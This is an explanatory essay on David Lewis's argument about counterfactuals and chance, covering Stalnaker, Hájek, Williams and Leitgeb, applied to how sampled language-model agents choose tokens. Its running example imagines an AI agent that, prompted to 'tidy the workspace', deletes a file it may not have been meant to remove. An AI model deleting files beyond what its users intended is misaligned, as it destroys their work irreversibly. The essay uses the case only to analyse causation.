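# Counterfactual chances and settled counterfactuals: what David Lewis's argument implies for evaluating sampled AI systems

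## Chance, counterfactuals and how a language model picks its words

A counterfactual is a claim about what would or might have happened if something had been different, such as "if she had struck the match, it would have lit". Courts and historians rely on such claims, and since the late 1960s philosophers have had a fairly precise theory of what makes them true. Robert Stalnaker and the American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) did most to build it. The theory has difficulty with outcomes that would have been a matter of chance. Suppose nobody tossed a certain fair coin. There may be a fact about which side it would have shown, or only the fact that each side would have had an even chance. Lewis argued in 1986 that there is only the even chance.

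The issue now bears on language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they usually pick their words partly at random. People who test a model want to know what it would have done under different instructions, but a model that picks at random could have acted differently even under the same ones.

An agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer. Suppose an agent's prompt, the text it receives before it starts, contains the line "tidy the workspace". With that line, the agent has a 0.88 chance of deleting a certain file. If only that line is removed, the chance is 0.03. On one occasion the agent ran with the line and deleted the file. Would it have deleted the file without the line?

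Without the line, the chance of deletion is 0.03, so roughly three runs in a hundred still end in deletion. The two numbers don't justify a quick "no", since this occasion could have been one of those runs. The dispute is over whether there is any fact about what would have happened on this occasion.

### Similar worlds

The usual way to judge a counterfactual comes from *A Theory of Conditionals* (Stalnaker 1968). Stalnaker starts with a procedure for deciding whether to believe a conditional. You add the antecedent (the "if" clause) to your beliefs, adjust the rest just enough to stay consistent, and check whether the consequent (the "then" clause) is now true. To say when a conditional is true, Stalnaker replaces the beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things could have been. The antecedent holds in this world, which "otherwise differs minimally from the actual world". The counterfactual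 is true if the consequent also holds there, and false if it does not.

Lewis's theory allows several worlds to be tied for closest, whereas Stalnaker's always selects a single world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis's version counts "if A were the case, C would be the case" as true when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but without C. It is also trivially true when no possible world contains A. For cases with finitely many worlds, Lewis's later paper *Ordering Semantics* covers both theories with the condition that C holds at every closest world with A.

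Adding a condition to a counterfactual's antecedent can change whether the counterfactual is true. The closest worlds in which someone strikes the match still contain oxygen and a dry match head, so the match lights. Stalnaker adds to the antecedent that the match soaked in water overnight, and in the closest worlds where that is also true, the match does not light. Similarly, the prompt changes "without the line" and "without the line but with a warning that the disk is full" lead to different worlds and may get different answers.

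Closeness between possible worlds differs from everyday resemblance, as Kit Fine pointed out in 1975 with the sentence "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war". The sentence seems true, yet a world where Nixon presses the button and a lucky short circuit stops the missiles looks far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis answered in 1979 with a ranking of what matters for closeness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) sets out. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread violations of natural law. The second is to keep the largest possible region of history exactly as it was, and the third is to avoid small local violations. Approximate likeness of particular events counts for little or nothing. The short circuit therefore adds a small violation, and the peaceful future it brings about does little or nothing to make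 that world closer to ours.

In the agent's case, the closest worlds on this ranking share the actual world's history until about the time someone wrote the prompt. The prompt then lacks the line, and later events follow the laws of nature. Lewis's standard reading typically holds the past fixed up to the time of the antecedent, so the operator and the permissions stay as they were. This rules out arguing that an operator who left out the line would have been more cautious and so would have withheld permission to delete files. Lewis calls such reasoning backtracking, because it revises the past to make sense of the antecedent.

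A "might" counterfactual makes a weaker claim than a "would" counterfactual. On Lewis's account, "if A were the case, C might be the case" denies that C would have failed to happen if A were the case, which means that at least one of the closest A-worlds is a C-world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an example that Lewis borrowed from W. V. Quine. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, Bizet might have been Italian, and Verdi might have been French, but neither "would" claim sounds right. Lewis concludes that the worlds where both are Italian and the worlds where both are French are equally close. Stalnaker holds that "similar" is vague here, and that every way of making it precise favours one nationality or the other. He also thinks that "might" in these sentences usually expresses what could be true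 for all the speaker knows.

Both philosophers can therefore accept that the agent might have deleted the file if the line had been absent. Lewis takes this to mean that the agent deletes the file in at least one of the closest worlds without the line, while Stalnaker usually takes it to mean that nobody knows whether the agent would have deleted it.

### Chance

Chance is the objective probability of a single event at a given time. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, Lewis (1980) distinguishes it from credence, which is how strongly someone believes something. A tritium atom has a certain chance of decaying within the year whatever anyone believes about it. He also distinguishes chance from frequency. A long series of fair coin tosses could produce any proportion of heads, so the proportion can differ from the chance of heads on each toss. If the agent has a 0.88 chance of deletion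 in each run with the line, an evaluator would expect about 880 deletions in a thousand runs, and a count near 880 would be good evidence for that chance.

Chances also change. In Lewis's example, someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon may be 42% at the start. By 11:30 the walker has strayed into a bad region and the chance has fallen to 26%. By 11:45, after some luck, it is 78%. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%. "What's past is no longer chancy," Lewis writes. The rule behind the changes is conditional probability:

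$$P_{\text{later}}(A) = P_{\text{earlier}}(A \mid I)$$

where $I$ is the complete history of the interval between the two times.

So the chance that the agent deletes the file depends on the time. It was 0.88 just before the run, and it is 1 now that the file is gone. The figure of 0.03 is the chance just before the run would have started in a world without the line.

### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens: words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, put the typical vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The context is all the text that the model has to go on, including the prompt, any tool results and whatever it has already written. From the context a neural network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.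 A score can be any real number, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying the behaviour of language models, gives the formula as

$$P(x_i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the high scores.

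Suppose that the agent's decision comes down to one token with two candidates, "delete" and "keep", and that at temperature 1 the chance of "delete" is 0.88 with the line in the prompt and 0.03 without it. With the line, the score for "delete" then exceeds the score for "keep" by $\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2. Without the line, it falls short by about 3.5. Dividing these gaps by a different temperature changes the chances.

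| Temperature | Chance of deletion with the line | Chance of deletion without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula would divide by zero in the last row, so at a temperature of zero software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time (greedy decoding). The formula approaches the same result as $\tau$ shrinks toward zero. In the toy case, this means the agent deletes the file when the line is present and keeps it when the line is absent, provided the scores are the same on every run.

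Setting the temperature to zero does not always solve this problem, though. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, cite several lines of evidence that models perform worse when they generate tokens deterministically. Some models also do not let the user control the temperature, including the nine on which Dai and Fan (2026) ran repeated counting tests in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*.

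At any temperature above zero, something has to pick a token from the probabilities, and that is the sampler. A simple one lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. Chatzi and colleagues write the network and the sampler as separate functions:

$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i)$$

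Here $S_{i-1}$ is the text so far and $D_i$ is the probability distribution that the network $f_D$ computes from it. The sampler $f_T$ combines that distribution with random values $U_i$, the sampling noise, and returns the token $T_i$. The model's policy is the learned function from a context to probabilities. Developers often also have the sampler ignore unlikely tokens, for instance by keeping only the $k$ most probable. The chance of a deletion therefore depends on these settings and the temperature as well as on what the model learned.

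The noise usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. Hydari and Iqbal describe the output as a draw from a distribution before the generator has its seed. They describe it as a deterministic function of the generator's state, the model's weights (its learned numbers), the context, the decoding procedure and the numerical details of the hardware and software once all of these are fixed. How far recording the seed fixes the output in practice is a separate question, as is whether a pseudo-random pick involves chance in Lewis's sense.

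The new token joins the context, the network computes a fresh set of scores, and the cycle repeats until the sampler picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response $y_1, \dots, y_L$ to a context $c$ is therefore a product:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_L \mid c) = \prod_{n=1}^{L} P(y_n \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

Lewis derives the same rule for chances in general. The chance of a stretch of history is the product of the chances of its parts, each taken at the time that part begins.

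Outside the toy case, the figure of 0.88 is a sum of such products over all the courses of events in which the agent deletes the file, and there are a great many of these. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of only 20 tokens. An early pick can also change everything after it, because the surrounding software turns the agent's text into an action, carries it out and feeds the result back into the next context. In their example of a customer-support agent, the same customer message leads to a clarifying question on one run and to a recommendation to escalate on another.

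### Another prompt, another seed, another training

What the agent would have done depends on which change we imagine. Changing the prompt, as in the question about the missing line, changes the context but not the policy. If we change only the seed, the line is still there and the chance of deletion is still 0.88, but the noise is different, so the agent might have kept the file.

Training the model differently changes the policy itself. If the developers had left out certain examples of file clean-up, the network might compute different scores from the same context. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so "the model they would have trained" may not refer to a single policy.

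We can ask what chance an outcome would have had under any of these changes, which is called a counterfactual chance. For example, the chance of deletion would have been 0.03 if the line had been absent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis gives such claims the form "If A were the case Pr (C) would be x", with the probability inside the consequent. This is an ordinary "would" claim about a chance, and the example is true if the chance is 0.03 in all the closest worlds without the line. Some philosophers instead define the number as the chance of C given A shortly before it became settled that A was false, but they have trouble saying how short a time that is. This difficulty mostly disappears for a language model because, given the weights and the decoding settings, the probabilities depend on the text in the context and not on how it got there.

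One can also ask for a settled counterfactual, a definite fact about whether the outcome would have occurred. The fact might be that the agent would still have deleted the file if the line had been absent, or that it would not have. People easily confuse counterfactual chances with settled counterfactuals, because "there is a 3% chance that it would have deleted the file anyway" can express either. The speaker may be giving the chance of deletion in the imagined situation, or may be unsure about a settled fact.

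Language model researchers are divided in the same way. Chatzi and colleagues use Gumbel-max sampling to compute a single answer by reusing the original noise, while others run the altered prompt again and report only how often each outcome occurs. An engineer deciding whether to remove the line from tomorrow's prompt can use the figures 0.88 and 0.03. But it is not obvious that an investigator can tell from them whether the line made the difference on the day the file disappeared.

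## Lewis's argument that chance events have no settled counterfactual outcome

The agent's two chances, 0.88 and 0.03, come from Postscript B to *Causation* (Lewis 1986). Lewis says that a cause can work by changing the chance of its effect. He then imagines someone who objects, using these numbers, that there must be a fact about what would have happened without the cause.

### Causing what might not have happened

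In Lewis's original 1973 paper, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. A cause leads to its effect through one or more steps of such dependence. Purely to save space, Lewis discussed only deterministic worlds, where laws and past conditions fix everything that happens, though he thought that most actual causation probably involves chance. People who believe that almost everything had some chance of not happening still make causal claims, such as that a short circuit caused a fire, and Lewis did not want an analysis that made nearly all of these claims false.

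Lewis had worked on the problem as a student. *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation* (Beebee, 2022) describes a term paper he wrote in 1963, in which pressing a button gives a light a 75% chance of flashing and a bell a 25% chance of ringing. Someone presses the button and the bell rings. Lewis thought that the pressing explains the ringing, even though the light was more likely to flash, because the bell would have been less likely to ring if no one had pressed the button.

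Postscript B builds an account of causation on this idea. If the effect would have had no chance at all without the cause, Lewis concludes that it would not have happened, so the 1973 analysis already covers the case. Some people object that things with probability zero do happen, as when a fair spinner stops at one precise angle. Lewis calls the zero a rounding error, since the spinner's chance of stopping there was infinitesimal, and an infinitesimal chance is still some chance. Zero chance is easier to identify in language models, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero. A deletion therefore has no chance only if the sampler discards every token that could lead to one.

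More often, the effect would still have had some chance of occurring without the cause. Lewis holds that the effect depends causally on the cause if this chance would have been very much less than the actual one.

His example is a bomb that you wire to a randomizer, a device that counts clicks from a radioactive source and sets off the bomb with whatever probability you choose. If you choose a low probability and the bomb goes off anyway, you still caused the explosion, because it would have been far less probable if you had never set up the bomb. Lewis supports this by noting that we naturally say a low setting makes it less likely that you will cause an explosion. If improbable events could not have causes, a low enough setting, say below 0.17%, would make it impossible for you to cause one, rather than just less likely.

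"Very much less" means less by a large factor, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a fall from 100% to 10%. In the agent's case, the line multiplied the chance of deletion by about 29, so it was a cause of the deletion on the 1986 account. But Lewis would not say that the line caused the agent to delete the file *rather than* keep it. Even with the line, there was a 12% chance that the agent would keep the file, and he thinks we cannot causally explain why a chance event happened rather than not.

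Nor does he assume that there is one definite chance that the effect would have had. Let $x$ be the actual chance of the effect $e$, let $A$ be the supposition that the cause is absent, and let the boxed arrow stand for "if … were the case, … would be the case". Lewis asserts

$$A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \exists y\,\big(\mathrm{Ch}(e)=y \ \text{and}\ y \ll x\big)$$

and does not need the stronger claim

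$$\exists y\,\big(y \ll x \ \text{and}\ (A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \mathrm{Ch}(e)=y)\big).$$

Suppose the operator could have left the line out in two equally close ways, by leaving a gap or by closing it up, and the chance of deletion is 0.02 with the gap and 0.03 without it. Then there is no single chance that deletion would have had, so counterfactual chances can be unsettled too, and the stronger claim is false. The weaker claim is true, because the chance is far below 0.88 either way.

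Many theories of probabilistic causation use conditional probabilities where Lewis uses counterfactuals. The probability of deletion given that the line is absent is the chance of both together divided by the chance that the line is absent. If software inserts the line into every prompt, the chance that it is absent may be zero, which would leave the conditional probability undefined, even though an engineer can still remove the line and run the agent. Conditional probabilities can also mislead when the two events have a common cause. For example, if careless operators tend both to write the line and to grant wide permissions, deletions would be correlated with the line even if the line had no effect.

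### The objector's 97%

Lewis expects some philosophers to find this account counterintuitive. They would say that, since the agent had a 3% chance of deleting the file without the line, there is a 97% probability that the file would have survived this time without the line, in which case the line caused the deletion. The remaining 3% is the probability that the agent would have deleted the file anyway, so that the line was not a cause. On their view, one of these is true, but we can't tell for sure which.

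The objector assumes that on every occasion the agent either definitely would have deleted the file without the line or definitely would not have. Even if that is granted, the 97% also depends on assuming that the actual deletion is no evidence about which kind of occasion this was. The agent might have been especially likely to delete the file with the line on occasions when it would also have deleted it without the line. Lewis objects to the first assumption and does not discuss the second.

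If that idea were right, Lewis says, the objection would succeed. The 1973 analysis would need no change, and the agent's case would be "a probable case of plain causation". The objection therefore depends on whether there is a settled counterfactual to which the 97% could apply.

### Looking for the hidden feature

Lewis argues by elimination. He does not number his premises, but the argument needs six:

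1. Whether the effect occurred without the cause would have been a matter of genuine chance.
2. If it is definitely true that the effect would have occurred anyway, some feature of the actual world makes it true. This is the hidden feature.
3. The hidden feature does so in the way that is normal for counterfactuals. It carries over to the imagined situation and, together with other conditions there, guarantees the effect.
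4. Facts about what happened later do not normally carry over.
5. As far as we know, everything about the world depends on its history, its laws, its chances and the conditionals that say what the chances would be after any given history.
6. We should not believe in a further kind of fact without a weighty reason, and an isolated intuition is not one.

The dry match head is a feature of the required kind, though not a hidden one, because together with the laws of nature it helps to guarantee the flame. So we might first look for the agent's hidden feature among the laws and the earlier history. But genuine chance is the uncertainty that remains after accounting for all the laws and prior conditions. If these guaranteed the deletion, the agent would have had no chance of keeping the file, which contradicts the objector's starting supposition that it had a 97% chance of doing so.

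The chances don't settle the counterfactual outcome either, nor do the conditionals that link them to history. A language model's weights and decoding settings supply conditionals of roughly this sort, but without the line they yield only a 0.03 chance of deletion, which guarantees neither that the model would delete nor that it wouldn't.

Lewis concludes that likeness in later history must normally carry no weight, even though a later fact can guarantee an outcome without having affected its chance beforehand. For example, if the agent deletes the file at noon, the file is missing at five past, but the deletion may still have been a matter of chance. If such later facts carried over to the situation without the line, the file would still be missing, the next program that needed it would still report an error, and the operator would still complain. The deletion would therefore have happened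 even without the line. The same reasoning would apply to almost any event that leaves traces, so hardly anything would count as a cause.

The word "normally" covers two exceptions. First, later history carries over if the imagined world could rejoin the actual one without widespread miracles or coincidences so extraordinary that Lewis calls them quasi-miraculous. Second, the absence of such coincidences carries over. Lewis thinks the first exception never arises in a world like ours and the second matters only where the outcome itself would be quasi-miraculous, which an ordinary deletion with a 3% chance is not.

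*A note on Lewis on counterfactual dependence in a chancy world* (1999) disputes that this treatment of chancy worlds rescues the counterfactual about Nixon and the button. In *Chances, Counterfactuals, and Similarity*, Williams (2007) finds the case against Lewis's original account strong where the laws are chancy, and proposes a different standard of closeness. A new standard would help the objector only if it brought over the later facts that settle one ordinary chance outcome without bringing over so many that causes disappear.

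The objector is left with a feature that is no part of history, the laws, the chances or the conditionals, and has to say that two worlds can differ in this feature alone. Both worlds could have the same operator, model, run, deletion and aftermath for the rest of time, as well as the same laws and chances, yet only in one of them would the agent have deleted the file if the line had been absent. The inhabitants could not find out by observation which world they live in.

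Lewis derives a contradiction only from the attempt to find the hidden feature in the laws and earlier history, so he does not show that settled counterfactual outcomes for chance events are impossible. His argument as a whole is that the objector's presupposition is "a metaphysical burden quite out of proportion to its intuitive appeal". Someone who thinks the intuition is strong enough to justify that burden can accept every earlier step and still hold that the counterfactuals are settled.

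The same reasoning rules out a definite "no". No fact carries over that guarantees the agent keeps the file, because it would have had a 3% chance of deleting it. On Lewis's theory, the agent therefore deletes the file in some of the closest worlds without the line and keeps it in others. It might have deleted the file and might not have, so it is not true that it would have deleted the file, or that it would have kept it.

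### Weightier reasons, from theology and physics

Lewis acknowledges in a footnote to *Causation* that some people have reasons beyond intuition for their view, though he does not think we should accept those reasons.

Some of these people are theologians. If God knows everything and governs the world without taking risks, God must know what creatures would freely do in situations that never arise. Adams (1977), in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, asks whether President Kennedy would have bombed North Vietnam if he had not been shot, and whether even God knows. The question goes back to a dispute between Jesuits and Dominicans in the 1580s over divine grace and human freedom. The Jesuits held that many human actions are not determined by logic or prior causes. Luis de Molina and Francisco Suárez nevertheless held that there are facts about what people would freely do, and God's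 knowledge of these facts is called middle knowledge. Adams (1991) distinguishes it from foreknowledge, which concerns only what will happen.

On the Jesuit view, the past and the laws leave open both free choices and radioactive decays. Lewis's argument by elimination requires only this, even if the two are otherwise not much alike. Philosophers of religion have a similar argument, called the grounding objection. It says that if nothing determines what Kennedy would have done, nothing seems to make the counterfactual true. Craig (2001), in *Middle Knowledge, Truth-Makers, and the "Grounding Objection"*, replies that it is far from evident that such counterfactuals need anything to make them true.

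This directly challenges Lewis's second premise. If Craig is right, the search for a hidden feature could fail and it could still be settled that the agent would have deleted the file. I don't think this makes the settled counterfactual much easier to accept, since the two worlds that match in everything else would still differ in what the agent would have done.

The physical reasons concern Bell's theorem, a result about pairs of particles whose measurement results are linked. The traditional derivation assumes hidden variables, unobserved properties that fix the results in advance. Lewis cites papers from 1977 and 1978 that instead assume "counterfactual definiteness", the principle that a measurement nobody made would have given some definite value, even if its result would have been a matter of chance.

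A simple version of the theorem shows what the principle contributes. An experimenter can measure each particle in either of two ways, and every measurement gives $+1$ or $-1$. Let $a$ and $a'$ be the results that the first particle would give, and $b$ and $b'$ the results that the second would give. A single run reveals only one result for each particle, and counterfactual definiteness supplies the other two. If the choice of measurement on one particle makes no difference to the result on the other, then in every run

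$$ab + ab' + a'b - a'b' = a(b+b') + a'(b-b') = \pm 2,$$

because one of the brackets is zero and the other is $2$ or $-2$. The average over many runs must then lie between $-2$ and $2$. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of about 2.83 for some choices of measurement, and experiments bear this out. Something in the derivation has to go, and the definite values of unmade measurements are one candidate.

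So the theorem assumes settled counterfactuals and provides no evidence that they exist. Some physicists liked the new version because it seemed to do without hidden variables, but Lewis writes that he "cannot tell the difference". The wave function is usually taken to be the complete description of a quantum system, and a definite value that does not depend on it looks to him like a hidden variable.

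### Counterfeit chance

Lewis also thinks the objector's intuition rests on a mistake. He suspects that the objector has not fully accepted that the case involves genuine chance, and is at least half thinking of counterfeit chance.

A deterministic world can have counterfeit chances in place of genuine ones. Suppose that a coin's exact motion fixes how it will land. Someone who learns everything they feasibly can before the toss may still believe in heads to degree 50%, and no further feasible inquiry will change this. A gambler can treat this 50% as a chance, but details too fine to discover in time distinguish the tosses that land heads from those that land tails. The figure also depends on what counts as feasible, so with a fast enough camera the same toss might have a counterfeit chance of 90%. A genuine chance of 50% would stay the same however much anyone learned about the past. Loewer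 quotes Lewis as saying that a deterministic world contains no chances except zero and one, a view that other philosophers dispute.

Lewis concedes that the objection "is well taken" where the chance is counterfeit. The fine details belong to earlier history, so they would have been the same without the cause, and together with the laws they would have settled the outcome. The hidden feature therefore exists and is not mysterious. The objector's 97% then measures how confident we should be about which details were present.

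Suppose the bomb went off on a high setting, and we ask whether it would have gone off on a low one. Whether this question has a settled answer depends on the randomizer. If it is clockwork, the position of its gears settles the answer, even if nobody ever looked at them. If it counts radioactive decays that are genuinely a matter of chance, then on Lewis's view there is only the chance of an explosion that the low setting would have given. The two devices could have the same dial and the same record over thousands of trials. Sampling noise is usually pseudo-random, so we cannot simply treat a language model like the radioactive device.

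The objector could reply that all chance is counterfeit and that the case as Lewis describes it is impossible. Lewis doesn't mind an opponent saying this openly. He objects only to an opponent who accepts the case and then quietly treats it as a different one. He also distinguishes the objector from Stalnaker, who accepts that either the agent would have deleted the file or it would not have, but thinks this is true because of how such sentences work, not because of a hidden fact.

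### The bombs on Flights 13 and 17

Lewis later found a fault in his account of chancy causation, but a different one from the objector's. He had known in 1986 that a cause can lower the chance of its effect. Suppose a reliable system is about to produce some result, and someone throws a switch that turns it off and turns on an unreliable system instead. By luck, the unreliable system works. Throwing the switch made the result less likely but still caused it. Lewis dealt with this by tracing the causation step by step. Throwing the switch raised the chance of some intermediate event in the unreliable system. By the time that event occurred, the reliable system was already off, so the event raised the chance of the result.

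The new problem was that something can raise the chance of an event without causing it. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) imagines that one terrorist places an unreliable, genuinely indeterministic bomb on Flight 13 and another places a similar bomb on Flight 17. The bomb on Flight 13 goes off, the one on Flight 17 does not, and a newspaper prints the headline "Airline bomb disaster". It would have printed the same headline if the other bomb had exploded instead, or if both had. The bomb on Flight 17 therefore raised the chance of the headline but clearly did not cause it.

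Lewis would like to count only increases in the probability of the chain of events through which the effect was actually caused. That would be circular, because it would use causation to define causation. He hopes for a noncircular way to say much the same thing, but admits he has none and sets the probabilistic case aside.

An agent's prompt could work like the two flights. Suppose one line asks the agent to tidy the workspace and another asks it to free some disk space. The log shows that the agent searched for large files and deleted this one because of its size. The tidying line may have made a deletion much more likely by adding a second way for it to happen, yet played no part in the deletion that took place. So, contrary to the 1986 account, the rise from 0.03 to 0.88 does not by itself show that the line caused the deletion. An investigator would also need to know how the agent came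 to delete the file.

The retreat does not help the objector. The six premises do not include the claim that raising an event's chance is enough to cause it, and Lewis still held in 2004 that chancy events have causes, even events with a slight chance of happening spontaneously.

But his argument against settled outcomes makes it harder to explain the Flight 17 case by saying that the bomb on Flight 17 was irrelevant because the bomb on Flight 13 would have exploded anyway. The explosion on Flight 13 was also a matter of chance. If it was still undecided when the second terrorist placed the bomb on Flight 17, the elimination argument seems to apply to it too, so without the bomb on Flight 17, the bomb on Flight 13 might not have exploded. Lewis could avoid this result by holding the actual explosion fixed, since the bomb on Flight 17 had no influence on it. His ranking of closeness does not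 settle whether he can do this, because it gives similarity in particular events "little or no" weight and leaves open which.

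## Philosophers who disagree with Lewis

Most of Lewis's critics agree with him that no hidden feature settles how a chance event would have turned out. They disagree about what this implies for counterfactual sentences such as "without the line, the agent would have kept the file." If the agent's choice of token was genuinely a matter of chance, that sentence might be false, indeterminate, or true because keeping the file was so likely, or it might have a probability but no truth value.

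### Stalnaker's excluded middle

Conditional excluded middle is the principle that every sentence of the form

$$(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B) \ \text{or} \ (A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \text{not-}B)$$

is true. Either B would have happened if A had, or B would not have happened. The principle follows from Stalnaker's theory, where a counterfactual's truth depends on a single closest world, because in any one world the agent either deletes the file or doesn't. Lewis rejects it because he allows several worlds to be tied for closest.

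Ordinary speech supports Stalnaker here. It sounds like a contradiction for an investigator to report that it is not the case that the agent would have deleted the file if the line had been absent, and also not the case that it wouldn't have. As Mandelkern (2019) notes in *Talking about worlds*, Lewis conceded in 1973 that the matching sentence about Bizet and Verdi sounds like a contradiction. It sounds even worse if the speaker adds that Bizet either would or would not have been Italian, which seems obviously true.

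But Stalnaker has to say which world is closest, and nothing about the actual world seems to favour one in which the agent keeps the file over one in which it deletes it. He replied in a 1981 paper, which *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* discusses, using a method that Bas van Fraassen had developed for sentences without truth values. We consider every choice of closest world that the facts allow. A sentence is determinately true if it is true on all of these choices, determinately false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate. "The agent would have deleted the file" and "the agent would have kept the file" are each true on some choices and false on others, so both are indeterminate. But on every choice, one or the other is true, so "it would have deleted the file or it would have kept it" is determinately true.

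Stalnaker illustrates the indeterminacy with a pair of stories, which Hájek quotes in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. In both, Tweedledee and Tweedledum argue about a fair coin. In the first, a thief runs off with the coin after it has been tossed but before anyone has looked. One of them is right about how it landed, though they will never know which. In the second, the thief takes the coin before the toss, so they can only argue about how it would have landed. Here Stalnaker finds "little inclination to say that one of them must be right". He says that neither counterfactual is true unless some fact makes it true.

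This is why Lewis called his disagreement with Stalnaker a small point of semantics and his disagreement with the objector a large point of ontology. Lewis and Stalnaker could agree on a complete description of the world and still differ over whether to call an "either it would or it wouldn't" sentence true. Only the objector wants to add a fact to the description. On Stalnaker's view, an investigator may say that the agent either would or would not have deleted the file, but no further inquiry could show which, because there is no fact about which it would have been.

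### Hájek: most counterfactuals are false

Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, thinks Tweedledee and Tweedledum are both wrong about the coin that nobody tossed. He thinks it is simply false that the coin would have landed heads, and that anyone who believes it has misunderstood chance. His slogan for this view is "chanciness undermines wouldiness". He compares the two to people arguing over whether a bluish-green car is blue or green, but considers the mistake about the coin worse, because the car's colour may be indeterminate.

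Hájek thinks the size of the chance makes no difference. Even if a coin had only one chance in a million of landing tails, it would be false that it would have landed heads if tossed. Quantum mechanics seems to give almost every process some tiny chance of going differently. A billiard ball could pass straight through the ball it hits, and someone who jumps might not come down. Hájek concludes that "If I jumped, I would come down" is false, as are most counterfactuals people utter. He thinks they seem true because people notice they are reasonable to assert. As Kocurek summarizes this view in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, such assertions are useful because a related claim about chance can be true, such as "If I jumped, I would very probably come down."

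Hájek agrees with Lewis that both "would" claims about the deleted file are false. They disagree about cases where one outcome is extremely unlikely, because Lewis wanted to keep saying that a plate would have fallen if someone had dropped it.

### Ten million heads in a row

Williams uses a fair coin that someone could toss ten million times to show that it is hard to protect such claims within Lewis's theory. Surely the coin would not land heads every time. But all heads is one of $2^{10{,}000{,}000}$ equally probable sequences. If the worlds where these sequences occur are all equally close to the actual world, then the coin lands heads every time in one of the closest worlds, and Lewis's theory implies that it is false that the coin would not land heads every time.

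Chancy laws also cause a problem for Lewis's original ranking, which gives high priority to keeping history exactly as it was. Suppose you walked along a cliff one day and played football the next. If you had jumped off, there would have been a tiny chance that particles rearranged themselves so that the world soon looked exactly as it actually did. This would break no law and would match actual history almost perfectly. The ranking therefore implies that if you had jumped off the cliff, you would have played football the next day.

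Lewis answered that quasi-miracles reduce a world's closeness. A quasi-miracle must be improbable and also form a remarkable pattern. Ten million heads and the return to normal after the fall would both be quasi-miracles.

John Hawthorne found a problem with this answer, and Williams thinks Lewis cannot escape it. Suppose people toss an enormous number of coins a million times each. A million heads in a row is remarkable, so Lewis has to say of each coin that it would not land heads every time. Philosophers use the name agglomeration for the principle that if one thing would happen and another would happen, then both would happen. Applied to all the coins, it implies that none would land heads every time. But with enough coins, at least one almost certainly would.

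Williams replaces remarkable patterns with atypical ones. A world is typical if its overall pattern of events has the simple features that its laws make very probable, such as roughly equal numbers of heads and tails in a long series of fair tosses. If people toss only one coin, a million heads in a million tosses is very atypical. If they toss enough coins a million times each, we should expect one of them to land heads every time, and a world where any particular coin does so is as typical as the rest. So Williams can say that a coin would not land heads every time if it were the only one in use, without saying the same about each coin in a huge collection.

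This repair needs adjusting for worlds that already contain infinitely many tosses. Long runs of heads will occur in such a world anyway, and one more makes the world as a whole no less typical. Williams therefore gives atypical events more weight when they happen near the place the speaker has in mind. This preserves the ordinary judgement about the coin in your hand, but it makes closeness between worlds depend partly on the conversation.

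The repair matters most when the agent is run many times. If evaluators ran it a thousand times without the line, the chance that it would delete the file every time is about $10^{-1523}$. Williams can say that this would not happen, whereas Hájek has to call even that claim false. A single deletion with a 3% chance is harder to classify, because Williams does not say how improbable one outcome must be to count as atypical. In Hawthorne's example, a monkey's brain happens to be set up so that it has a 20% chance of typing a readable dissertation, and Williams does not want to rule out that outcome.

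### Is a high chance enough?

A more direct way to rescue ordinary counterfactuals is to let a high chance make them true. Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, proposes that

$$A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B \ \text{is true if and only if} \ \mathrm{Ch}(B \mid A) \ \text{is very high.}$$

Leitgeb points out that "if you struck the match, it would light" seems to mean much the same as "if you struck the match, it would be very likely to light". We don't give up the first claim just because there could be rare exceptions. Leitgeb's proposal also relies on chance, which physics already uses, whereas Lewis needs a ranking of worlds. Leitgeb treats conditional chances as basic rather than defining them as ratios, so the chance of deletion given that the line is absent can exist even if software inserts the line into every prompt.

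Hájek argues that no high chance short of certainty is enough to make a "would" counterfactual true. He imagines tossing a coin 100 million times, with a 0.999999 chance of heads on each toss. If a high chance were enough, each toss would land heads, and by agglomeration they all would. But the chance of that is only about $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$, so by the same standard they would not all land heads.

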